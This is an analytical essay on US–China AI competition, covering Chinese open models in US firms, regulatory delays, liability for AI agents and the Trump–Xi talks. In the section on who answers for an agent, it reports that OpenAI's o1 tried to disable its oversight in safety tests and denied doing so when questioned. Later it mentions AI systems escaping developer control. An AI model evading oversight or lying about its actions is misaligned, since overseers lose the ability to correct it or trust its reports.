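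IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026) describes how Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere used Chinese models. Airbnb uses customised Qwen models to help with about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and to summarise roughly 250,000 support cases and calls. DoorDash had deployed 25 families of Chinese models that each cost it at least $5,000 in computing and operations. Anysphere built Composer 2, the flagship model of its Cursor coding tool, on a model from Moonshot, which became public only when an independent developer worked it out. Airbnb and DoorDash had paid the Chinese developers nothing, so their use would not appear in sales figures.

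Even the US government used a Chinese model. In September 2026, the website of the Federal Register, which publishes the export rules, offered a search tool that ran on Alibaba's Qwen. The FBI had already accused Alibaba of "malicious" copying of Anthropic's technology, according to AsiaOne's *US government website used AI search tool from China* (2026).

These cases support Duffy's first claim, because summarising calls and answering guests' questions are uses of functional AI that open models handle well enough for large companies. They fit less well with the idea that trustworthiness will set American products apart. Mark Montgomery, a cybersecurity expert at the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, said in *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) that companies would "as always" ignore security to save money at the start.

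That is a little unfair to Airbnb, which runs its models on servers in the United States. This greatly reduces the risk of sending customers' data to China, so Airbnb needs to trust Alibaba much less than someone using a Chinese chatbot does. The model may still have flaws or biases that ordinary tests miss. But open weights give customers more control over a model, so they don't have to trust its maker as much. Chinese developers now supply many of the best open models, although Duffy listed openness first among America's strengths.

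Nguyen's contribution to the January collection by McGuire and colleagues also suggests that people and companies can adopt AI before they trust it. He argued that organisations can't deploy AI confidently when they can't see what it is doing. Yet he reported that more than 80% of American workers use AI systems their employers have not approved. A similar share of critical infrastructure companies in the United States, Britain and Germany had deployed AI-written code, although 70% rated its security risk as moderate or high.

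In the same collection, Segal argued that a low price may not be enough either. He thinks most uptake abroad will depend on decisions by individual firms, and that a model has to work with local systems for payment, identification, data privacy and security. For example, a bank that wants an AI assistant to move money has to connect it to the national payment network and satisfy the local regulator. The model may be the easiest part to change. DoorDash told the committees that it could drop most of its Chinese models almost immediately, but would need six months to replace one that was built into a larger system. A supplier that does this integration work can keep a customer after a cheaper model becomes available.

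### How governments have chosen

Trust matters more when governments choose for themselves. Australia, an American ally, banned DeepSeek from government devices in February 2025 on security grounds, even though the chatbot was free. Germany has also tried to limit its use. In these countries, distrust is enough to rule out some Chinese products, as one would expect from Duffy's argument.

But allies can lose trust in American suppliers too. The Commerce Department restricted foreign access to Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models from 12 to 30 June 2026, according to AEI's *The Mythos Moment and the Reordering of AI Governance*. Anthropic couldn't screen users by nationality, so it turned both models off for everyone. Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, reportedly told other G7 leaders that this showed the danger of relying on American models. CFR's Matthew Ferren reported the remark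 in *The U.S. Is Losing the AI Credibility War* and argued that allies won't adopt models that Washington can withdraw without warning. The Stimson Center's *We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* drew a similar lesson about dependence.

The episode supports Duffy's argument that the United States damages its own position, but it complicates her claim about what other countries need. Canada and others lost access to frontier models, which are valuable for finding and fixing security flaws. Rich allies seem to want those as well as functional AI, and they want to know that nobody will switch them off. A downloaded Chinese model has an advantage here because its developer can't take it back. Access to future versions is less certain. The House chairs noted that some new Chinese licences require large commercial users to negotiate separate terms, and that Beijing had reportedly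 considered restricting overseas access to its most advanced models.

India, one of the two markets that Duffy said wanted to avoid dependence on either power, has used suppliers from both. In January 2025 its technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, said India would host DeepSeek's open models on Indian servers, and announced that a government programme had secured more than 18,000 GPUs, most of them Nvidia's. The finance ministry told its staff to keep ChatGPT and DeepSeek off office devices. In April the government chose an Indian start-up, Sarvam, to build a national model. This approach is roughly what people mean by AI sovereignty, a country's ability to run AI on its own terms. These choices suggest that India cared about price and control, and was not ready to trust either country's chatbots with official documents.

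Few developing countries have India's engineers or bargaining power. Jonathan Hillman, CFR's senior fellow for geoeconomics, wrote in the July 2025 collection that Huawei and other Chinese companies succeed abroad because they supply hardware, software, training and financing together. He said that in some smaller economies, they make the only offer. A government in that position can't choose American AI for its accountability until an American company offers it at an affordable price, with a loan to pay for it.

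## What does Duffy say about rules and diplomacy between the two powers?

Duffy thinks countries will disagree about who is responsible for what an AI agent does, and that those with permissive or centralised rules may gain an advantage while democracies deliberate. She argued this in her January 2026 essay "Governing AI Systems in 2026: Two Tracks, No Map", part of the collection by McGuire and colleagues. The disagreement is real, but the essay gives too little weight to how much companies value predictable law. She has said less about direct talks between Washington and Beijing. The September 2026 summit disappointed her, and she was surprised by how the administration talked about AI beforehand.

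### The January 2026 essay

The "two tracks" are the laws due to take effect in 2026 and the argument over what autonomous systems mean for law, rights and power. Duffy's geopolitical claims are mostly about that argument.

If an AI agent causes harm, the law has to decide whether the developer, the company using the agent or someone else is responsible. Duffy asks whether agents should be "legal actors" with duties or "legal persons" with rights, as American corporations are. She expects societies to answer differently. Governments with permissive rules could then attract investment in agents, much as offshore financial centres attract capital. She says China's state-centred model could suit large-scale deployment of agents better than the European Union's rights-based one, which would help Beijing shape how other countries use AI. She presents all this as a possibility and ends by asking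 which models will fill the vacuum "while democracies deliberate".

### The deadlines she listed

Duffy expected 2026 to bring serious enforcement of AI rules for the first time, but two of the broadest laws she listed will not take full effect on schedule. She wrote that the EU's requirements for high-risk AI, such as systems that screen job applicants, would take full effect in August. EU negotiators agreed in May to postpone most of them to December 2027, and those for AI inside regulated products to August 2028. Colorado's law was due to take effect in June, but in May the state replaced it with a narrower one that starts in January 2027.

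Illinois's rule that employers must disclose AI-driven decisions took effect on 1 January, as did China's amended Cybersecurity Law. California had already postponed its date for labelling AI content from January to August. Duffy also overstated the fine tied to the European deadline. She cited up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, which is the maximum for banned uses of AI. The maximum for breaching the high-risk rules is €15 million or 3%.

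The delays were foreseeable because the European Commission had proposed one in November 2025 and Colorado had already postponed its law once. They do support her more general point that implementing technology policy is "devilishly difficult".

American AI rules remain a patchwork. A Utah legislator, an industry representative and a privacy advocate disagreed at a December panel about whether federal law should override state law (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expects the patchwork to outlast the midterm elections, though the elections could bring a federal standard and closer ties to Europe.

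Duffy was more hopeful about this arrangement in October than in her essay. She told students that American states run schools, elections and much of health care and policing, so state and local decisions will determine how most people encounter AI. If so, slow federal lawmaking leaves less of a vacuum than she suggested in the essay.

### Who answers for an agent?

Duffy gives two examples of why the question is urgent, and both are weaker than they sound. The first is that OpenAI's o1 model tried to disable its oversight during safety tests and denied its actions in 99% of confrontations. It tried this in about 5% of runs, after testers had told it to pursue a goal at all costs. The 99% is how often it denied misbehaving when they questioned it afterwards.

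Her second example is a Chinese state-sponsored cyberattack that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025, in which AI agents did 80 to 90% of the work. But people chose the targets, so existing law can hold those people responsible if they can be caught.

A harder case would be an AI purchasing agent that signs a contract on terms no employee approved. One country's courts might hold the buyer to the contract, while another's might let the buyer recover its losses from the developer. Countries can therefore disagree in ways that matter to investors without making any AI system a legal person. Idaho and Utah have ruled out legal personhood for AI by statute.

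### Would developers move to permissive countries?

Some might, but the comparison with offshore finance is loose. A fund can move to the Cayman Islands largely on paper. An AI developer needs engineers, electricity, chips and, above all, customers, and the laws where those customers are usually apply to what it sells them. The EU's AI Act, for example, covers systems sold in the EU wherever the developer is based. So a permissive country can be a good place to test agents or use them locally, but it can't exempt them from German law when they work for a German bank.

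Companies also care about what might happen after they invest. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a developer spends $3 million to follow a strict country's rules and still faces a 1% chance of losing $50 million to a sudden ban or lawsuit. Its expected cost is $3.5 million. A permissive country has no compliance costs, but its rules are so unclear that the chance of the same loss is 10%, for an expected cost of $5 million. The strict country is cheaper unless the chance of that loss in the permissive country is below 7%.

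In June 2026, the United States had no general federal law on frontier models, but its restrictions led Anthropic to switch off Fable 5 and Mythos 5. *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026) argues for something between those extremes. Duffy's March 2026 article on the government's retaliation against Anthropic suggests a similar view.

### Does China's model suit agents better?

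China's government can order ministries and state companies to adopt a system, and citizens have fewer ways to challenge its decisions. Jessica Brandt, writing in the same collection as Duffy, thought China's authoritarian system might give it a structural advantage in adopting AI for national security. But Segal, also in that collection, warned that AI development in China differs across provinces, sectors and private companies. The spread of AI among users is also hard to measure.

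Beijing can also halt business activity quickly, a risk that investors in agents have to allow for too. It stopped the financial company Ant Group's share sale two days before trading was due to begin in 2020, and ordered the ride-hailing company Didi's app out of Chinese app stores in 2021. Duffy compares China only with the EU, although most of the leading developers are in the United States.

Even if China deploys agents faster at home, other countries do not have to copy its rules. Its influence abroad depends more on international bodies. China proposed a World AI Cooperation Organisation in July 2025, and the United Nations held a dialogue on AI governance in Geneva a year later. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* also describes how advanced economies are moving towards compatible child safety rules, in discussions that included India, Kenya and Brazil.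 Horowitz expected the practical work to happen in technical standards bodies, where American companies and officials would have to decide whether to attend and counter China.

In her essay, Duffy hardly considers whether the developers themselves could also fill the vacuum. In July, Nguyen and colleagues, including Duffy, wrote that industry and the administration might soon agree on a regulator for frontier AI modelled on FINRA, the industry-funded body that polices American stockbrokers under government supervision. They thought its success would depend on design choices already being made.

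The accord that followed in September was weaker. Trump and the heads of six companies signed a single page saying that each company "should" adopt four layers of controls and audits. Connor Martin, a former Treasury official, pointed out in CFR's *Trump's AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward* that the accord does not legally bind the companies, although they promised to meet regularly to set standards. That should worry Duffy, who told students she is deeply concerned about power collecting in a small group of people and companies.

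### The Trump–Xi talks

Trump and Xi met twice in 2026 and agreed to talk about AI, but set no limits on it. After their May summit in Beijing, both sides signalled interest in "guardrails" and agreed to further talks between officials, according to The Wire China. American media had reported three topics for the summit: unexpected behaviour by AI systems, autonomous weapons, and the misuse of open-source tools by non-state groups. But CSIS's *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid, About U.S.-China Tech Competition* found little sign of progress. In July, Trump confirmed plans for the first official AI dialogue of his presidency. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent would lead the American side, according to Asia Times. The Biden administration had held a round of AI talks in Geneva in 2024.

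Trump hosted Xi at the White House on 24 September. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reported that the two leaders agreed to set up an AI safety channel and, according to the White House, to call the technology "super intelligence". By November the plan had two parts, a formal dialogue and an emergency line for incidents, which Brookings' *What is next for the US-China AI safety dialogue?* discusses. An emergency line could matter if, for example, a criminal's AI agent attacked American banks from Chinese servers and Washington had to find out quickly whether Beijing was behind it.

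Most verdicts on the summit were harsh. In CFR's *The Limits of Trump and Xi’s Photo-Op Summit*, CFR fellow David Sacks wrote that the leaders had made no progress on regulating AI. Prescott (2026), in *Trump Had the Chance to Address U.S.-China AI Safety*, thought history might remember the summit as a fatal blunder.

At a press briefing the next day, Duffy said she had hoped for some pleasant surprises and got none (transcript in CFR's *Media Briefing*, 2026). She was a little surprised that Trump and Michael Kratsios, then the White House science adviser, had "double[d] down" on their language about AI at the United Nations after Bessent had been more open and diplomatic about safety. Doshi said at the same briefing that the AI dialogue was thinner than expected.

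Duffy evidently preferred Bessent's tone, but that doesn't show how much diplomacy she wants, which could be anything from an occasional phone call to a treaty. Her advice to Congress two weeks earlier, on the panel that Hendrix moderated, did not address China, so it doesn't show what she would want from Beijing either.

### A deal now or later?

McGuire thinks that talking to China about AI risks is reasonable but that a deal to govern AI development is "exceedingly unlikely" for now. He worked on arms control with Russia at the State Department and later led US–China AI policy at the National Security Council. In CFR's *How to Reach an AI Arms Control Deal With China*, published on the day of the summit, he argues that rivals have limited strategic weapons only when they were roughly equal or when one had concluded it could not win.

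McGuire's best example of the second case is the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles. The Soviet Union destroyed 1,846 missiles and the United States 846, and the treaty did not limit sea- and air-launched missiles, in which the United States led. Mikhail Gorbachev accepted this because he had decided his country could not afford the arms race. China trails in AI today, but McGuire thinks it still believes it can overtake the United States. He therefore wants Washington to convince Beijing that it can't, which he thinks would make a deal possible.

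Beijing's distrust is a further obstacle. An earlier CFR article by McGuire, *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*, says that leading Chinese military strategists see arms control as a way for great powers to protect their advantages, and believe that Soviet concessions contributed to the Soviet decline. Waiting to negotiate until China has given up trying to catch up would tend to confirm their view.

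McGuire's history is persuasive about treaties that limit a whole technology, but it applies less to narrower agreements. In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi agreed that humans, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons, although neither country had given up on leading in AI. An emergency line doesn't require either country to give up that goal.

Advocates of early cooperation start with dangers that exist whichever country is ahead. *Ahead of Beijing* (Kelly, Beall and Elmgren, 2026) described a trip to China shortly before the May summit to make the case for working together on loss of control, in which people can no longer correct or stop an AI system. If a system escaped its developers' control in either country, people in the other could suffer too. In *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026), former American officials gave the more self-interested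 reason that talks would help Washington learn about China's progress and vulnerabilities.

The main disagreement is about how long the two countries can wait for an agreement. McGuire's approach could produce a stronger one if dangerous systems are many years away. But if those systems arrive before China accepts that it has lost, waiting would leave both countries without an agreement when they most need it.

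Each side could draw on Duffy's work. Like McGuire, she treats China as an adversary in some areas and worries about AI that reflects authoritarian values. Her concern about hackers, armed militias and international crime rings is consistent with early cooperation, since neither government wants such groups to have powerful AI agents. But when students asked whether she feared that AI would end humanity, she said no, so she does not share the most alarming argument for a quick deal.

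She also told them that no country will be the "uncontested victor". If that is also true at the frontier, China may never reach the conclusion that McGuire's deal depends on.
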